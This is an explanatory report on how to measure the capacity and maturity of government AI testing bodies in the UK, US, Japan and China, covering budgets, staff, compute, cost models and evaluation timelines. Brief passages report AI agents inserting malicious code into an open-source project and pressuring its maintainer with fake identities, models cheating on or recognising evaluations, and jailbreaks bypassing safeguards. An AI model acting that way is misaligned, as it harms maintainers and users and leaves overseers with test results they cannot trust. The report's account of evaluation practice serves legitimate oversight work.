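# Measuring the maturity and capacity of government AI testing bodies

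## What government AI testing bodies do and what their capacity consists of

A government AI testing body is a public organisation that runs or commissions technical tests of advanced AI models. Most tests look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or providing knowledge that would help a novice make a chemical weapon. The UK and the US announced the first of these bodies in 2023, and several other governments followed.

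Officials tend to describe the strength of government AI testing bodies by their technical staff numbers, budgets, computing power and the number of models they have tested. These figures measure different things, and a body can score well on several of them but still be unable to test a new frontier model (one at the leading edge of what AI can do) before its public release.

### Founding, renaming and the international network

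The British body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month Bletchley Park hosted the first global AI safety summit. In February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to reform it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST (2025). In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to Giella's *Trump's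 superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). By 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using the center's present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Besides testing, its job also includes helping industry write voluntary standards and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

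Japan set up an institute in February 2024. Singapore, Canada and South Korea each have one too, and the European Union's AI Office does similar work, though it is mainly a regulator. These bodies belong to an international network, whose origin CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) traces to the Seoul summit of May 2024. The network's members first met in San Francisco that November. It has ten members, including Kenya and Australia, and has since dropped "safety" from its name to become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

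*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Testing was central to all three and informed their research, their work on standards and their cooperation with other governments. Their abilities already differed widely by October 2024, two years before anyone tried to rank them by headcount. Only the UK had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The US had the most detailed plans and around a dozen staff, while Japan intended to use tests developed by others and had ruled out doing its own research and development.

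### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation is a set of tasks given to a model, with a method for scoring the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft technical guidance from January 2026, divides the work into three stages: choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. A government body has to add two more stages, obtaining the model beforehand and acting on the results afterwards.

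CAISSI obtains models largely through voluntary agreements with developers. Araujo and colleagues thought it likely that government status helps in these negotiations, since a company that refuses risks being compelled later. The kind of access matters as well as the date. Testers may only be able to send questions to the finished product and read its replies (black-box access), or they may be able to examine its internal workings (white-box access). They may or may not see the version that existed before the developer tuned its behaviour. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) called these distinctions pivotal. If a model refuses all of a tester's requests, the tester learns little about its underlying ability beyond the fact that it refuses.

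Anyone can download an open-weight model, so testing bodies can easily get access to one, but they may have little time to test it before the weights are public. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model fell well short of the newest frontier models at hacking tasks. They had at most eleven days between the release and the planned publication of the weights, after which nobody could have recalled the model.

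Once a testing body has access to a model, it must decide what to test for. CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The AI Security Institute has a longer list, which includes whether models can copy themselves without help and whether they can manipulate people. A broad category such as "chemical risk" can't be scored until people who understand the threat define a specific ability to test. Some of what they need to know is secret, which is one reason for a government body to do this work.

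A testing body also needs someone to write the tasks. CAISSI did this through a partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject and Scale assembled 600 questions, which experts curated and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked. The partners announced their agreement in February 2025, and the test came out twenty months later, in October 2026. Even if building it took only part of that time, a body that waits for a worrying model before writing tasks will start too late. Scale ran the questions on roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half of them correctly. The best model scored about 67%, so the test can still measure improvement. A test is saturated once models score too high for it to distinguish between them, and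 the body then needs a new one. Scale also kept the questions out of circulation, because models learn the content of widely distributed tests.

The next step, elicitation, means getting the best performance a model can give by using suitable prompts, tools and computing budget. A model that fails with a clumsy prompt may succeed with a good one, so weak elicitation can produce the same low score as a safe model would. Scores can also come out too high if testers adjust their prompts on the same questions they later report. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) therefore recommends splitting the questions into separate sets, with a handful for exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. A test of 600 questions would then have 120 to 180 left for the final score. With 150 questions and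 a score of 50%, the sampling error is about eight percentage points either way, compared with four if all 600 had counted. Good elicitation thus uses up test questions as well as staff time, and a body with few questions has to choose between a biased score from reusing them and an imprecise one from splitting them.

Running the test takes computing power, engineers and containment. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that during routine tests at UK AISI in summer 2026, AI agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. A provider may also serve a degraded version of the model, for example one compressed to save money, in which case the score describes only that version. The network advises starting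 with small trial runs, comparing them with published results, and keeping complete logs that include the exact model version and settings.

Someone must then read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did. They can reveal that a model searched for the answers online, found a solution file left in the test environment, misread the instructions, or recognised that it was being tested and behaved differently. An average score reveals none of this. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in its evaluations of frontier models. Software can scan thousands of transcripts for such conduct, but people who know the subject have to check a sample of the results.

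A report should state how uncertain the result is and whether the developer's safeguards were on or off. It need not be public. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* said that UK AISI had so far shared its results primarily within government and with AI companies. It is then up to those readers to act on the results. The UK government says that companies work with UK AISI to strengthen their safeguards in response to its findings. Where a testing body has no power to order changes, whether a test has any effect depends on the developer's willingness to make them. A finding that arrives after release can still lead to a patch, but it is too late to inform the decision to release.

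The steps depend on one another, so strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Suppose a body has enough computing power for forty full evaluations a year and enough specialists to elicit capabilities and read transcripts for twelve, but developers give it early access to only five models. It can complete five evaluations before release, and doubling its computing power would not change that. This kind of shortage is visible in the number of evaluations completed, but poor quality may not be visible anywhere, because a body that skips elicitation or leaves the transcripts unread still produces a score and a report on time. A reader who relies on that report may be worse off than with no test at all.

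### Capacity and maturity

A testing body's capacity is which tests it can run now, on how many models, how fast and how well. Its maturity is how dependably it can repeat that work when its staff, its leaders, the government or the models change.

The American centre in 2026 shows why maturity and capacity need separate names. NIST's list of the centre's work includes evaluations of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and of GLM-5.2, which came out in June, as well as the joint Kimi K3 assessment in July. This work is evidence of capacity, at least for models whose developers publish the weights. During the same months, the centre's leadership kept changing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, says the centre gained and lost a director within days in April and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST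 has also served as acting director since then. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports, although it may not have stopped entirely, since NIST's list also has an entry on a Chinese model released on 14 August. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some observers think that could bring the centre prominence and money, while others fear for its independence.

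The centre may still be testing as well as it did in July without publishing the results, but this evidence does make its July performance a poor guide to next July's. CAISSI has also published draft guidance on measuring how much help a model gives a user, open for comment until February 2027. The guidance is some evidence that capacity could last, because written procedures are among the few things that remain when staff leave.

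A body can also be mature but lack capacity. With settled staff and a well-kept manual, it could run the same saturated test flawlessly every quarter and learn nothing about the newest models.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Programme evaluation, which assesses whether public projects work, sorts evidence using a standard chain of inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and goals. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), written for NIST, applies this chain to technical standards, but the same chain works well for AI testing bodies. Input indicators measure what a body has, output indicators measure what it produces, and outcome indicators measure what changes because of its work. A body controls its inputs, activities and outputs, but its outcomes also depend on other people.

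Six indicators come up again and again in claims about testing bodies.

| Indicator | Type | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical headcount | Input | Hands available to build tasks, elicit and read transcripts | Whether they have the right specialisms, or a model to test |
| Compute | Input | The upper limit on the size and number of runs | How much of it goes to testing |
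| Time to first published evaluation | Output | How fast a new body got through the whole sequence once | Whether it can do so again |
| Models tested before release | Output | Access and throughput together | The depth of each test, and whether the result came in time |
| Open tooling | Output, and an input to later tests | Engineering skill | The quality of the tests that the body runs with it |
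| Statutory powers | Input | A way to obtain a model from an unwilling developer | The skill to test it, and the will to use the power |

None of the six indicators measures outcomes. This is understandable, since outcomes are harder to count and even harder to attribute. Lane's central point is that before-and-after comparisons mislead because the world changes anyway. The effect of an intervention is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Suppose a model's safeguards blocked 60% of dangerous requests before a testing body reported their weaknesses and 90% at release. If a comparable model that no government had tested improved from 60% to 80% over the same period, the body can take credit for only 10 of the 30 percentage points. In practice, there are few frontier developers and they learn from one another's mistakes, so a clean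 comparison model may not exist. A modest outcome measure that is easier to obtain would be a dated record of the specific changes developers made after a specific finding.

### What makes an indicator valid

An indicator has what test designers call construct validity if it measures what people use it to judge. NIST has illustrated the usual failure with AI models, where people claim that a model has "mathematical reasoning" when the benchmark measured how accurately it answers maths problems. Concluding that an institute with over a hundred technical staff, such as UK AISI, can test any frontier model in time is a similar but larger leap.

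When choosing benchmarks, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes between those that measure an ability directly, those that are only conceptually related to it, and those that predict some later result. The same distinction can be applied to measures of a testing body's ability. The number of models tested before release is the closest to a direct measure. Headcount and compute are related to ability, but anyone who relies on them needs to explain how they contribute to it. Time to first evaluation might predict later performance, but the network has only ten members, too few to establish this statistically.

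A rough check on a figure is to ask whether it would fall if the ability it is meant to measure did. If a body lost all its chemists, it could no longer build or judge a chemistry test, but its headcount would fall only slightly, and its compute, published software and legal powers would not change. By contrast, if developers withdrew early access, the number of models tested before release would drop to zero within months.

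Even a valid indicator can become unreliable once people target it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed it in British monetary policy in 1975. An indicator is useful because the figure normally changes when people do the work it is meant to measure. When money or reputation depends on the figure, people look for easier ways to change it, and it reflects the work less well. Even without bad faith, a testing body under pressure to raise its count of models could run one quick question-and-answer test on many minor variants, and one that wanted a fast first publication could pick an easy test of a model already on the market. The network warns of a similar drift within evaluations, where testers who decide to score answers by machine tend to measure what a machine can score rather than what they wanted to know.

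Some indicators are easier to game than others. A testing body can easily inflate its headcount by reclassifying posts. It is much harder to fake a full set of test logs that includes the model version, prompts and settings, because another evaluator can rerun the test and compare the results. But governments are especially reluctant to publish logs from tests of dangerous abilities, so the evidence that is hardest to game is also the least open to outside inspection.

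## Staff, money and compute: official figures set against estimates of need

On its website, the AI Security Institute lists £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of computing equipment. The American centre gets $10 million a year. In November 2026, ABC News put that at about one-eighth of the British budget. At $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is about $88 million, so the fraction is closer to one-ninth.

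Figures for other bodies are hard to compare. The European Commission announced in May 2024 that its AI Office would employ more than 140 people, but that number included lawyers, economists and policy specialists. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year.

### What the American centre has, and what Congress has done

Congress settled the centre's $10 million for fiscal year 2026 in January 2026, more than three months into that fiscal year. NIST had to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for the centre, according to the wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending. The centre therefore had a maximum but no guaranteed minimum. It had also received $10 million in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would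 benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives a higher figure of about $15 million. This includes one year's share of a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The loan does not recur, and its purpose was narrower than the centre's present mandate. It may also have arrived unevenly. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* records a transfer of $4.3 million for "IT modernization" in 2025 from the General Services Administration, which runs the fund, and none in 2026. If that transfer was part of the loan, more than half of the loan was still missing from NIST's accounts when NIST prepared its tables in spring 2026.

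The administration asked Congress for a large increase for the centre in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, puts the request at $27 million, while a June budget update from NIST (2026) described a rise from $11 million to $28 million. The higher total appears to include both the $16.05 million increase requested for the centre and $0.95 million requested to cover inflation across all of NIST's AI work. About $5 million of the increase was for research and published evaluations that promote AI which "protects free speech and American values", so not all of it would have paid for tests of dangerous abilities.

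Congress has not yet agreed to the increase. In June, the House Science Committee unanimously backed a bill to give the centre a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year through 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must appropriate the money separately. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He acknowledged that nobody could yet say exactly how much money the centre needed.

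The appropriations are also unfinished. The House Appropriations Committee approved its Commerce Department bill in May. NIST's summary of that bill shows $725 million for its laboratory programmes, slightly less than the administration requested, and has no separate line for the centre. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five spending bills on 12 November. A stopgap law is due to expire on 11 December. Such laws normally continue the previous year's rate of spending. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes funding levels as still unsettled.

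| Annual amount | What it is | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | Ceiling in the fiscal 2026 appropriation | Most recent full-year figure |
| About $15m | The same, plus a year's share of the loan | The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026 only |
| $20m | Authorisation in the House bill | Through committee; supplies no money |
| $27m | Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | Congress has not decided |
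| $100m | Obernolte's amendment | Withdrawn |

Someone who wants the centre to look strong can cite a funding figure ten times the one a critic would use, and both figures are documented. Only the first two rows list money that the centre could have spent on tests in 2026.

### Announced money and spent money

The British figures can be misleading in a similar way. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) compared the £360 million (about $480 million) of government money behind the British institute with the roughly $10 million that the American centre would receive that year, a ratio of 48. But the £360 million is almost certainly a total for several years, since it would last about five and a half years at £66 million a year. The annual ratio is about nine, or six if the American loan is included.

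Part of the British budget also goes to outside researchers. The institute says it can mobilise over £15 million in grants for them. These grants may eventually produce better tests, but they don't add staff to examine new models now.

Even appropriated money can go unspent. In fiscal 2025, Congress appropriated $154.1 million for NIST's work on critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. NIST obligated $138.6 million of it, or about 90%, meaning that it signed contracts or otherwise committed itself to pay that amount. It can carry some of the remainder forward, and it planned to obligate $223.3 million in 2026, more than that year's appropriation of $203.4 million. But a year's delay still harms a testing body's work, because the models it would have tested are on the market by then.

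### Technical staff, total staff and posts

The AI Security Institute says it has over 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in all. The newspaper may have rounded down or repeated the technical figure, and the institute may have grown since, as its home page describes it as "scaling quickly". IFP estimates that such bodies have one support employee for every six to ten technical ones. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would mean about 110 to 117 employees in total, so the two figures may be close.

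The word "technical" is the bigger problem because it covers much more than testing. The institute's researchers also study how to control misaligned systems, make society more resilient, and measure how chatbots change political opinions. This research is valuable, and some of it leads to better tests. But a social scientist who runs persuasion experiments can't fill in for a specialist in network intrusion when a new model needs testing.

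American budget documents also distinguish positions (posts an agency may fill) from full-time equivalents (years of work people actually do). For 2026, NIST's AI line has 93 positions but only 82 full-time equivalents. The request for 2027 would add 34 positions but only 25 full-time equivalents, presumably because filling new posts takes part of the year. Reports of the request tend to mention the 34 positions, although the centre could count on at most 25 extra staff-years in the first year.

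Even these estimates may be optimistic. In 2025, the latest year with actual figures, NIST had 385 positions in critical and emerging technologies but 319 full-time equivalents, a shortfall of 17%. It planned for a shortfall of 8% in 2026. If the 17% shortfall also applied to the 127 AI positions requested for 2027, NIST would have about 105 full-time equivalents working on AI, rather than the 111 it planned for.

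None of these numbers is the centre's own headcount, because NIST's summary tables combine the centre with the rest of the agency's AI work. The last clear figure is around a dozen staff in October 2024. The centre has also used people not counted as employees. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researcher arrangements alongside federal hiring, and other agencies can lend the centre staff. If the centre has many such people, a count of permanent staff understates its present strength, but they can leave more quickly than permanent staff.

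Headcounts don't show turnover either. In October 2026, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. Losing three people would reduce UK AISI's technical staff by less than 3%, but it would take away a tenth of a 30-person body's workforce, and perhaps most of those who know how to negotiate access to a model.

Both countries also recruit people who don't expect to stay. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that the American centre should attract talented people for "tours of duty", and some UK AISI employees used the same phrase with The New York Times. If the average tour lasted two years, a body of 100 would have to hire 50 people a year to stay the same size. If each new hire needed three months to become useful, the body would lose 12.5 staff-years annually, an eighth of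 its capacity, and its published headcount would not show the loss.

### Compute that a body may use

The £1.5 billion is the least informative of the British figures. It is the value of the national computing programmes to which the institute has priority access but which it shares with other researchers, and it is nearly 23 times the institute's annual budget. It does not show how many hours of computing the institute has used or could claim at short notice.

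Much of the testing also runs on developers' servers, because testers normally have to send their questions there when a model's weights are private. The main limits are then the number of queries the developer allows and how much they cost. A national supercomputer is more useful for running open-weight models and for the institute's own experiments. Because scores on some tests rise with the computing budget, the most useful figure would be the amount spent on computing for each evaluation. A testing body could publish that without revealing anything dangerous about the questions.

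IFP's cost model includes about $5.7 million (£4.3 million) a year for compute at a well-equipped American centre. If the British machines lasted five years, £1.5 billion would come to £300 million a year, and a body of that size would need about 1.4% of it. This crude comparison suggests that a testing body could manage with a small, guaranteed share of such a programme and would gain little from the rest.

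### What an adequate American centre would cost

IFP's estimate, published in 2026 after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, gives costs for two versions of the centre. A "limited" centre ($26 million a year) would run core evaluations of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, but would have little time to work with industry or foreign partners. An "equipped" centre ($84 million a year) would do everything set out for it in the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, and would run more tests more often.

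IFP sorted the centre's duties into four groups and estimated how many people each would need, after talking to members of leading evaluation organisations and looking at the staffing of similar bodies, including UK AISI. It assumed a salary of $195,200 per person, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It then multiplied this by 1.8 to cover NIST's internal running costs, giving a total of about $350,000 per person.

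IFP then added 10% to the staff bill for other overheads. On that larger sum it added another 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for compute. The whole model can be written in one line:

Total = employees × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18

Each employee therefore costs about $454,000, including a share of all other costs. The breakdown below is worked back from IFP's two totals. Only the top row is IFP's own; the others are derived from its ratios and rounded.

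| | Limited centre | Equipped centre |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $26m | $84m |
| Staff | $20.0m | $64.7m |
| Other overheads | $2.0m | $6.5m |
| Contracts and grants | $2.2m | $7.1m |
| Compute | $1.8m | $5.7m |
| Implied employees | 57 | 185 |

IFP's costs for the four groups of tasks provide a partial check. IFP puts developing evaluations and standards at $24.6 million, monitoring AI and running evaluations at $13.7 million, sharing findings and working with industry and other countries at $10.2 million, and bringing expertise into government at $3.5 million. The $52 million total pays for about 149 people at $350,000 each. Adding one support employee for every six to ten of them brings the total to between 163 and 173 people, and the budget to between $74 million and $79 million. This is $5 million to $10 million below IFP's headline figure of "up to" $84 million. The equipped centre is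 therefore better described as having 165 to 185 employees than exactly 185. IFP lists its individual costs in a public spreadsheet, which takes precedence over these derived figures.

NIST's budget request is a more independent check on the cost per person. The agency asked for $16.05 million and 34 new positions, or about $472,000 per position. IFP's model gives $454,000, about 4% less.

The cost per person is reasonably secure, so the model can also be used to estimate roughly how many people the American centre could afford. At IFP's prices, $10 million pays for about 22 employees, $15 million for 33 and $27 million for 59. The centre's actual headcount may well have been different.

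The same calculation does not work for the UK. At IFP's cost per employee, a budget of $88 million would pay for about 194 people, but the institute reports only "over 100" technical staff. Grants, compute and research contracts probably account for much of the gap. Vacancies could also contribute, and British overheads may differ from NIST's. Headcount therefore cannot be reliably estimated from a budget, even when the cost per employee is known.

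### How far the cost model can be trusted

IFP's most questionable assumption is that tests, once built, can run "for many years" before they need major updates. It expects most of the centre's early technical work to go into building tests, and argues that because they last, the people who built them can move on to running them or to other work.

How much this matters depends on how long a test stays useful. The $24.6 million for evaluations and standards pays for about 70 people. Suppose, for illustration, that they all build tests and need a year to produce a full set. If the set lasts five years, replacing it takes an average of 14 people, leaving 56 for other work. If it lasts two years, 35 are left, and if it lasts one year, none are. At $454,000 per person, the 56-person difference between a five-year and a one-year lifespan is worth about $25 million a year, almost the entire budget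 of the limited centre.

Recent experience supports the shorter estimates of how long tests last, at least in cybersecurity. In spring 2026, UK AISI found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. A test that the best models can finish is saturated, or nearly so. IFP itself called those companies' model releases a significant jump in the ability to carry out large cyberattacks without human help, which is hard to reconcile with tests that last for many years. Some tests will age more slowly. A well-designed check for hidden backdoors may stay useful for longer than a set of hacking exercises, and the software that runs tests can remain usable after the questions are outdated. But a budget that assumes most test builders can move to other work after the first year or two is too optimistic.

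The flat salary is a smaller weakness, and IFP acknowledges it. The rate is too high for administrators and too low for senior technical staff, so the errors partly cancel out, though they might not in a body that has to recruit from AI companies. If a third of the equipped centre's staff cost 50% more than the model assumes, the total would rise from $84 million to about $98 million.

The compute allowance is weaker still, because the published cost model ties it solely to the staff bill. The real cost depends on how many models the centre tests, how many tests it runs on each and how much computing it allows per test. If a centre gave models longer to work on each problem, it could need ten times the compute with the same staff. Compute would then cost $57 million and the equipped centre about $135 million.

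The estimate of need is also partly circular. IFP compared its staffing estimate with UK AISI's, so the rough similarity between the equipped centre's budget and the British one isn't independent evidence that either is large enough. Nobody in these debates has started from a list of expected model releases and worked out how many people it would take to test them all in time. IFP also points out that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as the UK does. That may work as an argument about priorities, but testing a model takes the same effort whatever the size of the government.

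Finally, only part of the $52 million for the centre would pay for tests. The two groups of tasks closest to testing account for $38.3 million, or about 74%, and that includes writing standards. The rest would pay for work such as representing the US in international standards bodies and briefing other agencies.

### Hiring

The pay figures give reason to doubt the cost model's assumption that a centre with enough money can fill its posts. UK AISI pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000), according to The New York Times. That is almost exactly the federal salary in IFP's model. Many of the institute's employees turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Similarly, Kratsios told Congress that the experts the American centre needs could easily earn more in the private sector.

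If a pay scale limits each offer to $195,000, a larger budget lets a body make more offers but not more attractive ones. IFP therefore suggests using special federal hiring authorities to pay senior researchers above the normal ceiling. The House bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too, acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear.

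Application rules also affect whom the testing bodies can hire. A NIST advertisement for a research scientist at the centre required American citizenship and an application through the federal jobs website, with a résumé of no more than two pages. Reviewers would ignore anything after the second page, which is awkward for a researcher whose qualifications are mostly papers and software. The British institute can recruit from abroad. Xander Davies, who leads its team that tries to break through models' safeguards, is an American computer scientist who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

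Still, the British case shows that a government can recruit such people without matching commercial pay. The institute's senior staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it offers recruits access to unreleased models and influence over how governments respond to them. An American centre with an uncertain budget can offer less of both. Money may help most by making the job look secure. A dependable budget of $27 million could attract more good applicants than $84 million that Congress might withdraw after a year.

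This makes hiring time and vacancy rates better indicators than budget size. If a body has money for 60 testers but has filled only 40 posts, more money will not help it test the next model. If all its posts are full and qualified applicants are waiting, more money probably would help. None of the headline figures for either country shows which situation applies.

### From staff to completed evaluations

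Even if a body fills its posts, the number of models it can test depends on how much staff time goes into evaluations, how long each evaluation takes and when the models arrive. The following example is illustrative and does not use inputs from any real testing body.

Take a team of 30 testers who each work 220 days a year and spend half their time on evaluations. The other half goes into building new tests, writing reports, advising officials and learning about new models. The team has:

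30 × 220 × 0.5 = 3,300 staff-days a year

If a full evaluation takes 120 staff-days, the team can complete 27 a year, each costing about $248,000 at IFP's prices. This estimate assumes that an evaluation covers several risk areas and includes elicitation and reading the transcripts, which can run to hundreds of pages according to IFP.

Twenty-seven looks like plenty if developers release two important models a month. But the team has to finish each evaluation while the result can still affect the release. In a 30-day window, the period that current US policy provides for, there are about 21 working days:

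30 × 21 × 0.5 = 315 staff-days

That is enough for two complete evaluations and part of a third. If models arrive two at a time, evenly through the year, the team can test all 24 before release. If the same 24 models arrive in four clusters of six, it can test only two from each cluster in time, or eight in total, and misses two-thirds of the releases despite an annual capacity of 27.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that an evaluation takes 120 staff-days. If it takes only 60, the team can complete 55 evaluations a year and five in a single window, but if it takes 240, the team can complete only 13 a year and one in a window. A body can more than double its apparent throughput by making its evaluations shallower, so a throughput figure means little unless the body also reports what each evaluation included.

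Some testing windows are shorter than 30 days. The British and American testers of Kimi K3 had at most eleven days, seven or eight of them working days. In that time, the illustrative team would have had 105 to 120 staff-days, barely enough for one full evaluation. The real testers concentrated on hacking, and narrowing the assessment in this way is the sensible response to a short deadline. Testing open-weight models is also becoming more urgent. UK AISI found that recent ones matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

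A body can also suspend its other work. If all 30 testers spend the whole window on evaluations, they have 630 staff-days, enough for five evaluations. With four clusters of six models, that raises the number tested before release from eight to 20. The institute may have done something similar in April 2026, when it published its findings on Claude Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, although the announcement date does not show when its testers first got access. But four such surges a year would take 1,260 staff-days away from building tests and other work, about 38% of the time the team normally spends on them, just when better models are making the old tests obsolete.

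A surge also helps only if the right people are available. Suppose each evaluation needs 20 staff-days from a chemist, and two of the 30 testers are chemists. At half time, they can provide 21 staff-days in the window, so the team can complete only one full evaluation, even though its total staff-days would allow two. Working full time, the chemists could cover two models. A third full-time chemist would raise that limit to three, whereas ten more software engineers would leave it at two.

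## Published evaluations and counts of models tested before release

Staff and money limit how many evaluations a testing body can complete, but they aren't evidence that it has completed any. To judge output, officials and their critics usually look at how long a new body took to publish its first evaluation and how many models it has tested. Both figures vary greatly depending on how their terms are defined.

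### Time to first published evaluation

UK AISI published its first test results in May 2024, covering five models that were already publicly available and that it did not name. This was about six months after the government created the institute in November 2023, and about 13 months after the Foundation Model Taskforce began in April 2023. The longer figure is a fairer comparison for any government starting from nothing, because the institute was the taskforce under a new name and continued its work.

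The American institute published its first evaluation of a model about 12 months after the government announced the institute in November 2023. The evaluation, a joint report with UK AISI on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out in November 2024. The US took twice as long as the UK counting from one British start date, and slightly less time counting from the other.

The definition of "evaluation" matters just as much. If it covers only tests of a named model before its release, the May 2024 results are excluded, and the first British evaluation is the joint report published with the Americans. The British figure then rises to 12 months from the institute's founding, the same as the American figure, or 19 months from the start of the taskforce.

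| Body and start of the clock | First published evaluation | Months |
|---|---|---|
| UK, taskforce (April 2023) | Five unnamed models, May 2024 | 13 |
| UK, institute (November 2023) | Five unnamed models, May 2024 | 6 |
| UK, institute (November 2023) | Named model tested before release, November 2024 | 12 |
| US, AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | Named model tested before release, November 2024 | 12 |
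| US, reform into CAISI (June 2025) | DeepSeek models, September 2025 | About 4 |
| Japan, institute (February 2024) | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 32 at most |
| China, CAICT | Benchmark launched in April 2024 | No usable start date |

The four-month figure for CAISI is the least meaningful, because the centre took over an institute that was already testing models. NIST published the centre's evaluation of several DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025. Counting from the date a government renames a testing body makes the figure misleadingly short.

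The Japanese figure is a maximum, since an earlier publication would shorten it. On 30 October 2026, Japan's institute published a technical note and a detailed report on how well GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, develops attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The model scored more than double its predecessor's result. In 2024 Japan planned to rely on tests developed by others, so a long wait before publication would partly reflect a decision about the institute's purpose.

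Measuring the time from a body's founding to its first publication doesn't work for China, because the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, is decades older than the models it tests. CAICT launched an AI safety benchmark in April 2024, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. ChinAI compared three Chinese safety evaluations in 2025 and judged CAICT's the best for regular updates, which is evidence of maturity that the time to first publication doesn't capture.

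A more useful measure is the time from a model's release to the publication of its assessment. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, according to NIST. The American centre published its assessment on 17 September, 34 days later, and the Japanese institute took 77 days. The two reports may differ in scope, and official clearance could account for part of either delay. But this comparison does not require a founding date, and anyone can repeat it with the next model.

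### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The 2024 joint test examined an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and how well its safeguards resisted attempts to bypass them. The testers compared the model with its predecessor and with OpenAI models. They found that publicly available jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse) routinely got past its built-in safeguards.

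NIST lists the work as a pre-deployment evaluation. The two institutes tested the model before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, but published their report on 19 November, four weeks after the release. Anthropic could have used the findings when deciding whether to release the model, while a hospital or bank choosing a model in those four weeks could not have used them.

In December 2024 the institutes published a second joint report, on OpenAI's o1. It covered hacking, biology and software but, unlike the first, not safeguards. A count of evaluations gives both reports the same weight despite this difference in scope.

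### What the headline counts contain

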